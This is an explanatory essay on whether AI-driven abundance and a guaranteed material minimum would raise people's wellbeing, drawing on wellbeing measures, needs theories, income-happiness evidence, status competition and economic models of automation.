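# Basic needs, status and wellbeing: would AI-driven abundance make people better off?

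## The claim, the policy and how wellbeing is measured

Subjective wellbeing is people's own report of how they feel and how they judge their lives. Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how much money improves it. AI-driven abundance would mean that AI greatly raised output per person and lowered the prices of many goods. This prospect makes the question practical, because governments could guarantee food, housing and medicine to everyone if machines supplied them cheaply enough. The questions are whether people would then feel better and whether still more output would add to their wellbeing.

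One answer is the baseline view. Once people have enough to eat, a decent home, health care, energy and schooling, they want much the same things as one another, and how well they feel from then on depends on how they sleep, whom they have around them and how much control they have over their own lives, more than on their status. The view bundles three statements, any of which could be false while the others are true:

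1. Material needs have a ceiling, so a society can meet them in full.
2. People who have reached that ceiling want similar things (the convergence claim).
3. Those things are sleep, relationships and autonomy, more than status.

Autonomy means acting by one's own choice and having real options, and it is compatible with relying on other people. Status means standing relative to others, either rank in income or respect from people one knows. The convergence claim does not imply the statement about sleep and relationships, because people might converge on wanting high status, which most of them could not have.

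The view has several versions and no single author. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, comes close to it in Katie Couric Media's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Give Us More Time To Be Human*. Kass writes that for people who have the basics, happiness follows relationships, purpose, creativity and community rather than wealth, status or job title. His list does not include sleep or autonomy. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships are what will remain when machines can do everything else.

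### The material minimum, as cash or as services

A basic needs baseline is a guarantee that everyone has the material minimum (food, housing, health care, energy, schooling), in the form of cash, services or both. The idea comes from development policy. In 1976 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, held a World Employment Conference with delegations from 121 countries. According to *Basic Needs* (1978), a briefing paper from the Overseas Development Institute (ODI) in London, the delegates counted as basic needs both what a family consumes privately (adequate food, shelter and clothing, plus some furniture and household equipment) and what a community provides for all its members, such as clean water, sanitation, transport, schools and health care.

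The delegates refused to equate this with bare subsistence, and they expected the standard to vary by country and change over time. They also included freely chosen employment, both as a source of income and as an end in itself, because they thought it gave people self-respect and dignity. A guarantee for a world in which AI does most of the work has to leave out employment or include a substitute for it.

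Writers already disagreed in 1978 about what "basic needs" meant. ODI found that some used the phrase for food, shelter and clothing, while others used it for needs that were psychological as well as physical, relative to what other people have, and "not finite but expanding" as each satisfied need gives rise to another. The baseline view depends on the narrower definition, or at least on a list of needs that grows more slowly than output, because under the wider definition material needs have no limit.

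Once a government has settled on a list of basic needs, it can give people money to buy the items or supply them itself. Giving money probably requires a higher minimum, as ODI pointed out, because people who can choose how to spend it will not spend all of it on the listed items. One of today's two main proposals would give people money, and the other would supply the items directly.

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to every citizen, regardless of income or employment. Evans (2026), in *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*, describes a national example. Since November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 43,000 citizens, has offered each of them 800 dollars a year in four payments. The scheme costs about 30 million dollars a year, paid from a trust fund under an agreement that gives the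 United States military access. One senator wants conditions, such as keeping children in school or up to date with immunisations. The finance minister replies that these would exclude few people and cost a lot to enforce.

The scheme is structured like a basic income but pays far less than a material minimum. One recipient told Evans that the average person earns less than 200 dollars a week, so a year's payments equal somewhat more than four weeks' wages. Funding is also limited. The Marianas Business Journal puts it at 6.6 million dollars a quarter, or about 165 dollars each for 40,000 people. The World Bank is adding enough to bring the third and fourth payments back to the level of the first.

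The other proposal is free basic services. *Universal Basic Services*, a chapter by researchers at the New Economics Foundation and the London School of Economics, traces the label to a 2017 report and describes the proposal as a critical alternative to basic income. "Basic" means enough to meet a need, rather than the least a person can survive on. "Universal" means that people receive services according to need, not ability to pay.

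South Africa has a partial version, in which municipalities give poor households 6,000 litres of water and 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, according to the South African Government's *How do I access free basic municipal services?*. The government says that much electricity covers basic lighting, a kettle, some ironing, a radio and a small black-and-white television. The figure dates from 2003. A minister has proposed a much larger allowance, but according to Polity (2026), it is unclear who would pay.

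South African households have to pass a means test, so the scheme is not universal. New Mexico, by contrast, made child care free for families at every income level on 1 November 2025. The governor's office counts 16,706 more children enrolled since then. More than half of the new enrollees had already qualified under the older, income-tested programmes, which suggests that means-tested programmes can miss many of the people they are meant for.

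Supporters of basic income object that free services decide in advance what people need. The strength of this objection depends on the convergence claim. If people near the minimum want much the same things, little is lost when a government chooses for them. But if autonomy is one of the things they want, they lose something when someone else chooses, even if the choice is a good one.

### Three measures of wellbeing

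Whether any of this makes people better off depends on the measure used. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes standard survey questions for national statistics offices. By 2023, close to 90 percent of its members collected data on life satisfaction, according to its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). The exact question wordings below come from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025).

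- Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. Interviewers ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and the respondent picks a number from 0 to 10.
- Emotional wellbeing is the balance of good and bad feelings from day to day. Interviewers go through a list of feelings ("How about worried?") and the respondent rates each one for the day before, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time).
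- Meaning is the sense that one's life has purpose. The respondent rates, again from 0 to 10, how far "the things you do in your life are worthwhile".

Statisticians calculate a single figure for emotional wellbeing by subtracting a person's average score for bad feelings from their average score for good ones. The result ranges from −10 to +10. Because the questions are about the previous day, which may have been unusual for any one respondent, the OECD advises against using them in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

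Some measures of wellbeing include rest or autonomy, which is a problem for the baseline view. The OECD list of bad feelings includes "tired", and a mental health scale in the same guidelines includes the item "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". The questions on meaning belong to a broader set that also covers autonomy, with an item on being able to do what one really wants and values. If a researcher uses such a scale and finds that people who sleep well or direct their own lives have higher wellbeing, part of that result comes from the scale itself including sleep or autonomy. The life satisfaction question does not have this problem because it mentions neither.

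The three measures can also give different results for the same person, such as someone who has lost a job. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed people to reconstruct a day activity by activity and say how they felt during each one. The employed were more satisfied with their lives and felt better during similar activities. But when the researchers weighted each activity by the time it took, the average feeling over the day was the same for both groups.

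That is possible because the employed spend much of the day at work, which people tend not to enjoy. Suppose an unemployed person rates every hour of the day at 4, while an employed person rates free hours at 5 and working hours at 3. If work fills half of the employed person's day, both average 4.

Unemployment seems to affect people's judgement of their life as a whole more than their daily mood. "Most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days," researchers write on the website of SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, but being asked to reflect on their lives reminds them that they are unemployed. Their answers about mood and life satisfaction are both valid, but someone who looked only at mood would conclude that losing a job does little harm, while someone who looked only at life satisfaction would conclude that it does a lot. It therefore matters which measure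 a statement about "happiness" is based on.

### Standard deviations and doublings

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how spread out scores are. When scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of about 0.2 SD usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

Unemployment is another example. In *The Measure Matters*, an analysis of time-use data, respondents rated their lives on an imaginary ladder, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 6. Employed people scored 0.45 points higher than unemployed people, but the two groups did not differ in happiness, negative feelings or meaning. The standard deviation of the ladder scores was 1.21, so the gap was 0.37 standard deviations, which is between small and medium. If the scores followed a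 bell curve, a gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to above roughly 64 percent of it.

A large gap in wellbeing between two groups can explain little of the variation across a whole population. In the same data, whether people were employed, unemployed or outside the labour force accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ladder scores, largely because few people are unemployed at any one time. Arguments about whether income or status "matters" often confuse the size of a gap with the share of variation it explains.

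Income needs a different yardstick. Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes wellbeing as rising with the logarithm of income. In symbols,

wellbeing = a + b × log(income),

where a is a starting level and b sets how steep the relation is. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars a year counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000. An extra 20,000 dollars is a full doubling for the person who starts at 20,000; for the person at 100,000 it is worth about a quarter as much.

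The formula implies that moving money from rich to poor raises average wellbeing, provided the transfer does not shrink the total. If 2,000 dollars moves from someone on 200,000 to someone on 20,000, one income falls by 1 percent and the other rises by 10 percent, and the gain in wellbeing is more than nine times the loss. The formula also has no satiation point, meaning no income beyond which more money stops helping. A tenfold rise in income, or about 3.3 doublings, adds the same amount of wellbeing for rich and poor, though each doubling takes twice as many dollars as the one before.

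The logarithmic relationship between income and wellbeing doesn't establish whether doubling someone's income is worth much. Scott Alexander and Cassie Pritchard, two writers who argued about this online in the summer of 2026, start from the same estimate. A fourfold difference in income is associated with about as large a difference in momentary happiness as being a caregiver, and less than a third as large a difference as having a headache. Pritchard calls that small. Alexander answers that rich people are rich every day, so the fair comparison is with having a headache every day.

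### Why the claim matters for AI

Elon Musk and other leaders of AI companies have promised a world without scarcity. If the baseline view is right, most of the benefit of such a world would come early, from bringing everyone up to the material minimum. A society rich enough to guarantee everyone that minimum would not need to become much richer for its people to live well. Abundance beyond that level would add little to wellbeing, because more goods do not by themselves give anyone a friend or a night's sleep.

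Taken at face value, the log relation contradicts the second half of this, because it implies that every further doubling of income should still help. But it mostly describes differences between people and between countries, and economic growth over time may work differently. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O’Connor, 2026) describes the paradox: richer countries are happier on average at any one time, yet over the long run a country's economic growth has no meaningful correlation with growth in its happiness.

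*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of how people fare without ordinary paid work, concludes that purely material measures such as a basic income are valuable but "highly insufficient". Its reasons include that jobs provide more than money and that people who depend on payments may lose control over their lives.

How much people stand to gain depends on what they already have. The Marshall Islands' finance minister told Evans that 46 percent of people in the last census were worried about where their next meal would come from. For them, even the early part of the promised abundance would be a large change. On the baseline view, a household that has long had the minimum would notice much less, unless the extra output somehow gave it more time, company or control.

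## The case that a guaranteed minimum gives people most of what they need

### Keynes and the two kinds of need

The main idea behind the baseline view is nearly a century old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected the "economic problem", by which he meant the struggle for subsistence, to be solved or nearly solved by then if there were no major wars and no large rise in population.

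Keynes thought this possible because he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to rise above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living, but he thought absolute needs could be satisfied, "much sooner perhaps than we are all of us aware of".

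Keynes thought material needs would be met when people preferred to spend their further energies on things other than getting richer. On that test his forecast looks poor. He suggested a fifteen-hour working week, and Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, which returns to his essay because of AI, judges his prediction about work to have been far off. What this implies depends on why people still work long hours. If they do it to keep up with one another, Keynes's distinction survives. If they do it because a decent life costs more than he supposed, material needs have a higher limit than he thought, or perhaps no limit.

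Keynes doubted that having enough would make people content. He viewed the coming age of leisure with "dread", and pointed to the rich of his own day as a warning. He thought most of those who had an independent income but no "associations or duties or ties" had failed to live well. He also thought that for a long time everyone would need some work to be contented, though three hours a day would be enough.

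### Theories of universal needs

Keynes did not list the absolute needs. The best-known list is the hierarchy that the American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world* summarizes it as food, sleep and sex first, then safety, then love and belonging, then esteem, and finally "self-actualization", which roughly means becoming what one is capable of being. On a strict reading, people turn to each level only after satisfying the one below, but Maslow allowed many exceptions and thought most people were partly satisfied at every level at once.

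The evidence that human needs follow a strict order is weak. Such an order would suit the baseline view, because a government could meet the most basic needs and people would then move on to love and friendship by themselves. According to Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023), the most influential review of the tests is Wahba and Bridwell's from 1976. Some of the studies it covered asked people to rank their needs, and none of those produced Maslow's order. Others used factor analysis, which looks at which answers go together across people. That method can't test the order, because a correlation between two needs doesn't show which one people find more important on average.

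The baseline view requires only that needs are few and shared, not that they come in a fixed order. But if they have no fixed order, people who are short of food also need company and control over their lives now, so a government can't leave these for later.

Two other needs on Maslow's list fit the baseline view badly. The first is sleep, which he put at the bottom with food, so it is a physical need that poor people have too. The second is esteem, which for Maslow included reputation. The psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues went further when they revised the pyramid. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they put caring for children and relatives at the top and made self-actualization part of the needs for status, esteem and mating. If they are right, people will still want status once they are well fed.

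Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, asked what people need whatever their goals. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, restates their argument. To pursue any goal, a person has to form aims, have beliefs about how to achieve them, and act. This requires a working body and a mind that can choose, so physical health and autonomy are basic needs for everyone. Someone who lacks them suffers "serious harm", which the theory defines as being badly disabled in pursuing one's own idea of a good life.

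In Doyal and Gough's theory, autonomy depends on mental health, on understanding the culture one lives in, and on having real opportunities to act. They list eleven "intermediate" needs that support health and autonomy in every culture. Any government would include most of these in a material minimum: food and clean water, housing, health care, education, and economic security. The list also includes close relationships, which a government can't provide.

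The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports the objection that distributing things by need is paternalistic. Gough replies that universal needs can be met in different ways, as many kinds of house can provide shelter. He also wants experts to combine their knowledge with what the people concerned know about their own lives. The New Economics Foundation's *Basic human needs* (2014) supports the theory on practical grounds, since a government can plan for needs that are the same everywhere and at all times, and can measure its progress towards meeting them.

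The theory's most useful claim for the baseline view is that needs are satiable. More food or more security in childhood improves health or autonomy by smaller and smaller amounts, and beyond some point not at all. This is probably the best argument for a ceiling on material needs. But Gough admits that health care is a difficult case, because very large sums can still buy small improvements. He also sets the standard for health and autonomy at the best level any country has reached, or at a higher level if that is materially feasible. If AI made much longer healthy lives feasible, the standard would rise too, so in health, at least, the ceiling may rise with output.

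The theory also doesn't support the convergence claim as worded, because that claim is about what people want and the theory is about what they need. A diabetic can need insulin without having heard of it, and people often want things that harm them. Gough rejects Maslow's approach for this reason, since Maslow was explaining motives. Gough also doesn't equate harm with unhappiness. He distrusts happiness scores for comparing cultures and periods, because people adapt to their circumstances and some cultures encourage modest answers. A government could therefore meet everyone's needs in his sense without raising anyone's reported life satisfaction.

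Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people have three innate psychological needs (Deci and Ryan, 2000, *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*). These are autonomy, the sense that one endorses what one is doing; competence, the sense of being effective at it; and relatedness, the feeling of mattering to other people and being cared for. Deci and Ryan count something as a need if people do well with it and badly without it, whether or not they say they value it. They argue that power and the urge to acquire things fail this test, because countless people are psychologically healthy without much of either. This is the most direct theoretical support for ranking relationships and autonomy above status. Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, describe their theory as one of the most widely researched in psychology.

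The baseline view's list leaves out competence, one of the three psychological needs in the same theory. Deci and Ryan say all three are necessary: "one or two are not enough." The omission matters more if machines do most of the work, since a job is one of the places where adults get to be good at something. Competence doesn't require a job, however. One of Deci and Ryan's examples is a man who loses himself in playing the piano in the evening, which he could not do if someone forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him. But he had to learn the piano first, and a monthly payment doesn't provide that skill.

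### The argument step by step

With these theories behind it, the baseline view can be written as an argument:

1. Food, housing, health care, energy and schooling improve people's lives a great deal up to some level and very little above it.
2. A society with enough output can bring everyone up to that level, and AI-driven abundance would make this cheap.
3. Above that level, how well people feel depends mostly on sleep, relationships and autonomy, and this is true of nearly everyone.
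4. More output does not by itself produce sleep, relationships or autonomy.
5. One person can rise in rank only if someone else falls, so growth can't raise people's rank on average.
6. Therefore a government should use the new output to guarantee the minimum, and should expect little improvement in wellbeing from output beyond it.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to support the guarantee. The doubt about further growth also depends on steps 3, 4 and 5, so it could be wrong in more ways. Step 1 supports both conclusions, because if goods matter a great deal below the ceiling and hardly at all above it, then getting everyone to the ceiling is urgent and going further is fairly pointless.

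### A model with three people

A simple model shows how the steps fit together. Let a person's wellbeing, in points, be

wellbeing = consumption + sleep + relationships + autonomy + rank.

The numbers that follow are invented. Each 5,000 dollars of yearly income gives one point for consumption, up to four points at 20,000 dollars, the material minimum. Sleep, relationships and autonomy are worth zero to two points each. The person with the highest income gets one point for rank, the middle one gets zero and the lowest loses one. If two people tie, they split the points for their two places. The rank points always add up to zero.

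The three people are a cleaner with good friends and no say over her time, a nurse who works nights, and an investor who sleeps well, does as he likes and has no close relationships. Machines that the investor owns then triple output. He keeps all of the gain unless there is a guaranteed minimum, in which case he pays a tax that brings the other two up to 20,000 dollars.

| | Sleep + relationships + autonomy | Before | Output tripled, no minimum | Output tripled, with minimum |
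|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 1 + 2 + 0 | $5,000: 3 points | $5,000: 3 points | $20,000: 6.5 points |
| Nurse | 0 + 2 + 1 | $15,000: 6 points | $15,000: 6 points | $20,000: 6.5 points |
| Investor | 2 + 0 + 2 | $40,000: 9 points | $160,000: 9 points | $140,000: 9 points |
| Average | | $20,000: 6 points | $60,000: 6 points | $60,000: 7.33 points |

Without the minimum, the tripling doesn't change anyone's wellbeing. Even the investor gains nothing, because he was already above the ceiling and had the highest rank. With the minimum, the average rises by a third of the cleaner's and nurse's combined gain, and the investor loses no wellbeing by paying for it. The nurse gains a full point from consumption but loses half a point from rank, because the cleaner has caught up with her. The cleaner gains that half point, so the change in rank doesn't affect the average.

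Growth can raise the average more if the investor doesn't keep all of it. If all three incomes tripled, to 15,000, 45,000 and 120,000 dollars, the average would reach 7 points without any guarantee, and adding the guarantee would raise it only to 7.33. Growth also makes the guarantee much easier to pay for. Before the tripling, giving everyone 20,000 dollars required taking half of the investor's income and leaving all three incomes equal. Afterwards it takes an eighth of his income.

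Now suppose output triples again, with the guarantee in place. The average stays at 7.33 because everyone has reached the ceiling on consumption and the rank points still sum to zero. In this model, more output can raise the average in only two ways.

The first possibility is that the consumption term has no ceiling. Suppose it follows the logarithmic relation instead, rising one point per doubling of income. If everyone shares proportionally in the gains, the second tripling adds about 1.6 points per person, as does every later tripling. The other possibility is that higher output raises some of the remaining terms. If machines take over the night shift, the nurse may gain a point of sleep. If the cleaner can afford to turn down the worst hours, she may gain a point of autonomy. Those two changes would raise the average from 7.33 to 8, with no change in what anyone consumes.

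The guarantee does well even if wellbeing never stops rising with income. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the cleaner gains two points from the guarantee and the nurse about 0.4, while the investor loses about 0.2. So someone who rejects the idea that wellbeing levels off still has a good reason to support the minimum, but loses the main reason for thinking that growth beyond it is pointless.

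The model's weakest assumption is that its terms can be added together. This lets a surplus of one thing make up for a lack of another, which is why the friendless investor scores highest. Gough denies that needs can be traded off in this way: "More education is of no help to someone who is starving." Deci and Ryan would object too, since they hold that nobody thrives when one of the three psychological needs is neglected. A crude alternative is to score people by their worst-met need. All three people then score zero before the tripling, because the cleaner has no autonomy, the nurse no sleep and the investor no relationships. They still score zero afterwards, with or without the minimum, unless the money changes one of those things. On this version, the minimum is necessary for a good life but doesn't provide most of one.

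### Who holds the view now

Most writers who come near the baseline view emphasise one part of it. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), supports the guarantee. It assesses twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies and recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set line. Its reasons are that AI may displace much labour and that everyone should share in the gains. Someone could accept both reasons and still think that more income always makes people better off.

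Others focus more on what the output is for. Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting catastrophe is too small an ambition and that AI should help establish the conditions for human flourishing. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* treats GDP growth as valuable only to the extent that it improves people's lives. Its list of what makes a life go well starts with supportive relationships but also includes engaging work and a sense of achievement, which is close to the competence that the baseline view leaves out.

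The doubt about growth is most explicit in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy* (Humm, 2026). Humm, an artist and former technology executive, wants this century to maximise prosperity instead of growth, and asks what becomes of a society that has built its economy, welfare state and sense of purpose on wage labour. He notes that Japan and South Korea are automating quickly while trying to stop their populations from shrinking, and wonders whether automation and population decline might eventually complement each other. If machines replace the missing workers, output per person can rise while total output stays the same.

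Gough reaches a similar position from climate change. He wants to bring everyone up to the threshold, now and in future generations, and at this stage of his argument he takes no position on inequality above it. Production today can damage the climate that later generations' health depends on, which gives him a reason to be wary of growth. The three-person model leaves this reason out, and it would be weaker if AI helped make energy clean.

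In 1930, Keynes thought that avarice had to remain respectable for "at least another hundred years", because nothing else would get people out of economic necessity. That period ends in 2030, but the date matters less than whether people have escaped economic necessity, which the Marshall Islands, for example, has not yet achieved.

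## Three opposing views: more income, scarce status, lost work

People who reject the baseline view object to different steps in its argument. Some think more income keeps helping people after they have the minimum. Others agree that more goods would do little for people who have enough, but think these people then want higher status than others, which growth can't give to everyone. A third group thinks people need to be useful, and that AI could take away their chance to be useful even while making them rich.

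### More income keeps helping

Several leaders of AI companies promise far more than a minimum. On 29 September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" at the White House with President Trump. Hilotin (2026) explains in *Elon Musk* that a basic income guarantees people a minimum, whereas Musk expects machines to produce so much that everyone can live far above it. Musk also used the phrase "universal high income" in 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Fore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that he has since suggested money might "not even matter".

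Musk's main example at the White House was medicine. He said robots and superintelligence could give everyone in the world better care than anyone present received. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back, and Musk replied that jobs have always changed. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the exchange and adds that Americans spent 14,775 dollars each on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, yet live about 3.7 years less. About 26.7 million of them had no health insurance at any point in 2025. So a country can spend a lot on medicine without getting it to everyone. But medicine also supports Musk's side, because Gough found it harder to set a ceiling for medicine than for any other need.

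Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "radical abundance". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses the idea at more length in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which lists the five areas where he expects AI to improve lives most: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. Only one of these, poverty, is mainly about income. If AI led to a cure for depression, people far above the material minimum would feel better without buying much else, so part of his prediction could come true even if the baseline view is right about money.

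Amodei has also suggested that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. Output would triple in about eleven and a half years at 10 percent, or about six years at 20 percent. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he worries that economic power will become concentrated and that people whose abilities AI has overtaken could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

None of this shows that people would be happier, but Stevenson, an economist writing for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, expects the gains from AI to raise average wellbeing a lot if many people share them, and only a little if they go to a few. This is because life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income.

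She argues that income helps by improving health and nutrition, lengthening lives, and paying for things people buy once they have the basics, such as air conditioning, smartphones and concert tickets. Growth has also moved people out of dull or physically unpleasant jobs. Higher income can also buy some sleep, company and control, as when the cleaner in the three-person model turns down the worst hours. If income helps mainly by buying these things, then the baseline view is right about what matters but wrong that more income won't help.

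The difference between shared and concentrated gains is easy to work out. Let ten people stand for the ten tenths of a population. Nine of them have 30,000 dollars a year and the richest has 100,000. AI then adds 300,000 dollars a year to their combined income. If wellbeing rises by one unit per doubling of income, a person's gain is

gain = log₂(new income ÷ old income).

| Who gets the $300,000 | Each of the nine | The richest person | Average gain |
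|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in equal amounts | $30,000 → $60,000: 1 unit | $100,000 → $130,000: 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | $30,000 → $54,300: 0.86 | $100,000 → $181,000: 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Only the richest person | no change: 0 | $100,000 → $400,000: 2 | 0.20 |

The same money raises average wellbeing nearly five times as much when all ten people share it equally as when the richest person gets everything. If only the richest person gained, AI would have to raise that person's income to about 67 million dollars a year to match the equal split, which would take more than 220 times as much money. Most of the benefit depends on the other nine getting a reasonable share, but incomes don't have to become more equal. In the middle row, the richest person still has more than three times as much as each of the others, and the average gain is almost as large as under the equal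 split.

The last row assumes that nobody minds the richest person pulling further ahead, and Stevenson doesn't rely on a dislike of inequality either. She also thinks the gains from AI are likely to be concentrated early on. Serving one more customer costs a model's owner almost nothing, so a few firms could take most of the value long before typical wages rise.

Stevenson's claim that more income helps assumes other things stay equal, so if people became richer and lonelier at once, the loneliness could outweigh the money. She also doesn't rule out that extra income stops helping above some level nobody has reached yet. And she finds no clear link between income and meaning, so her work supports the third view as well as the first. The Easterlin paradox would be a more serious problem for her argument, because it concerns growth over time, which is what AI would bring.

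### Status stays scarce

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth, however long it continues, can't satisfy wants for positional goods, whose value to the owner depends on having more or better than others. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A degree is partly a positional good. If one of ten applicants for a job has a master's degree, it may get her the job. If all ten have one, the employer has to choose on some other basis, and nine applicants have spent a year studying for a job they still didn't get. They may have learned something, but the degree no longer puts anyone ahead.

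Growth also makes such goods more expensive compared with everything else. Factories can make more shoes when people can afford more, but nobody can make more paintings by Van Gogh, an example from *A world without work?* (Alfano and Maffettone, 2025). If all bidders for one become three times as rich, the same person wins the auction and pays roughly three times the price.

Robert Frank, another economist, studied the spending races that result. Suppose two families with equal incomes live on the same street and have an equal chance of getting the one free place at a good school. Either family could secure the place by paying an extra 10,000 dollars a year to rent an identical house next to the school, unless the other did the same. Suppose also that the place is worth 6 points to a family, and that the other things 10,000 dollars could buy, such as shorter working hours, are worth 2.

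If neither family moves, each keeps its 2 points and has an even chance of 6 more, for an average of 5. If one moves alone, it gets 6 and the other is left with 2. If both move, each still has an even chance of the 6 points but has spent the money, so each averages 3. Moving adds a point whatever the other family does, so both move and end up with 3 points instead of 5.

Neither family in this example is envious or vain. Alfano and Maffettone also stress that people often compete for rank defensively, because falling behind leaves them and their children worse off. Frank and two colleagues describe how a race can also spread down the income scale in an "expenditure cascade", in which the rich spend more, the people just below them respond, and so on. Frank's remedy is a steep tax on high spending. In the example, any tax that took more than one point from a family that moved would keep both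 families where they were, so neither would pay it.

On both this view and the baseline view, growth can't raise everyone's rank. But on the baseline view, rank is only a minor part of wellbeing, while on this view people care about it a great deal, and more so once they have enough to eat. If so, a guaranteed minimum would relieve hardship but leave people competing as hard as before, which could harm their sleep and friendships.

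In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, applies this idea to AI, starting from the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects AI to make everything machines can produce cheaper in the same way, so that people become richer in real terms and spend more of their income on things machines can't supply.

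To work out what those things are, Imas borrows the French theorist René Girard's idea of "mimetic desire", or wanting something because other people want it. He and the economist Kristóf Madarász ran experiments in which people bid for a product. Bidders were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same item when they learned that some people, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it. They were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer anything about the item's quality from a random exclusion.

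In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for human-made and AI-generated art prints that they believed to be either one of a kind or one of many copies. Being one of a kind added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated art. Imas concludes that people see anything made with AI as reproducible, even when they know only one copy exists. He therefore expects spending and jobs to move to a "relational sector" in which the person doing the work is part of what the customer pays for. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, performers and craftspeople. He notes that Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas.

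The bidding experiments measured what people will pay, not how they feel afterwards. They also imply that the buyer's extra pleasure depends on someone else going without, so a society can't produce more of it for everyone. But much of the relational sector doesn't depend on exclusion. A patient values a nurse's attention whether or not other patients get any. If AI moves spending towards exclusive prints, the status view is right and average wellbeing hardly changes. If spending moves towards nursing and teaching, being richer gets people more of what they want, according to the baseline view. Imas groups both kinds of spending together, which suits his question about jobs but obscures a difference that matters for wellbeing.

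Some also object to the forecast about jobs. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, replied under the essay that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend close to none of their income on human performers. He argued that inventors kept coming up with new things to buy, and that AI would speed this up. Amodei doubts that the human touch will save enough jobs. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors. Imas himself accepts that workers' share of total income may fall. He argues only that it won't fall to zero, and says his account fits rich countries better than poor ones.

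Alfano and Maffettone take the same reasoning to its limit in a thought experiment where everyone owns a machine that makes any product for free. Expensive shoes would no longer impress anyone, because everyone could have the same pair. Human time would still be scarce, because each person has only 24 hours a day. People who wanted to stand out would therefore ask for things that had taken someone hours to make, and in exchange would offer hours of their own work or money that represented it. Paid work would continue even though nobody needed it to live.

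The authors think work could improve, because the machine would act like a generous basic income and let people refuse bad jobs. Their argument assumes that people will keep competing through what they buy. People could instead compete at chess or for online followers, and neither requires hiring anyone. The argument also depends on human time being hard to fake, but some shirtmakers already offer embroidered initials on machine-made shirts to make them look handmade.

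### People need to be needed

On the third view, the danger is that nobody will depend on what people do. Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) makes this precise in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He then divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy and advancing science. He gives hospitality and crafts as examples of supplementary work, and suspects that academic economics is another.

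Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. If people did only bottleneck work, the economy's output in the long run would be

output = A × (Q + H).

Q is the amount of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everything people do, and A converts computing power into goods. Machines and workers now make each other more productive, but the plus sign means that in this economy workers' output is simply added to that of machines. Their wages equal the cost of the computing power that could replace them, since no employer would pay more. Supplementary work pays less than that, because otherwise machines would take it over too.

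Suppose people's work is worth 100 units of computing power and A is 1. When the economy has 100 units of computing power, output is 200 and workers earn half of it. If half the workers stopped working, output would fall by a quarter. When computing power reaches 9,900 units, output is 10,000. Workers still earn 100 in total, but this is now 1 percent of output, and if half of them stopped working, output would fall by 0.5 percent. Restrepo's title refers to this result. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

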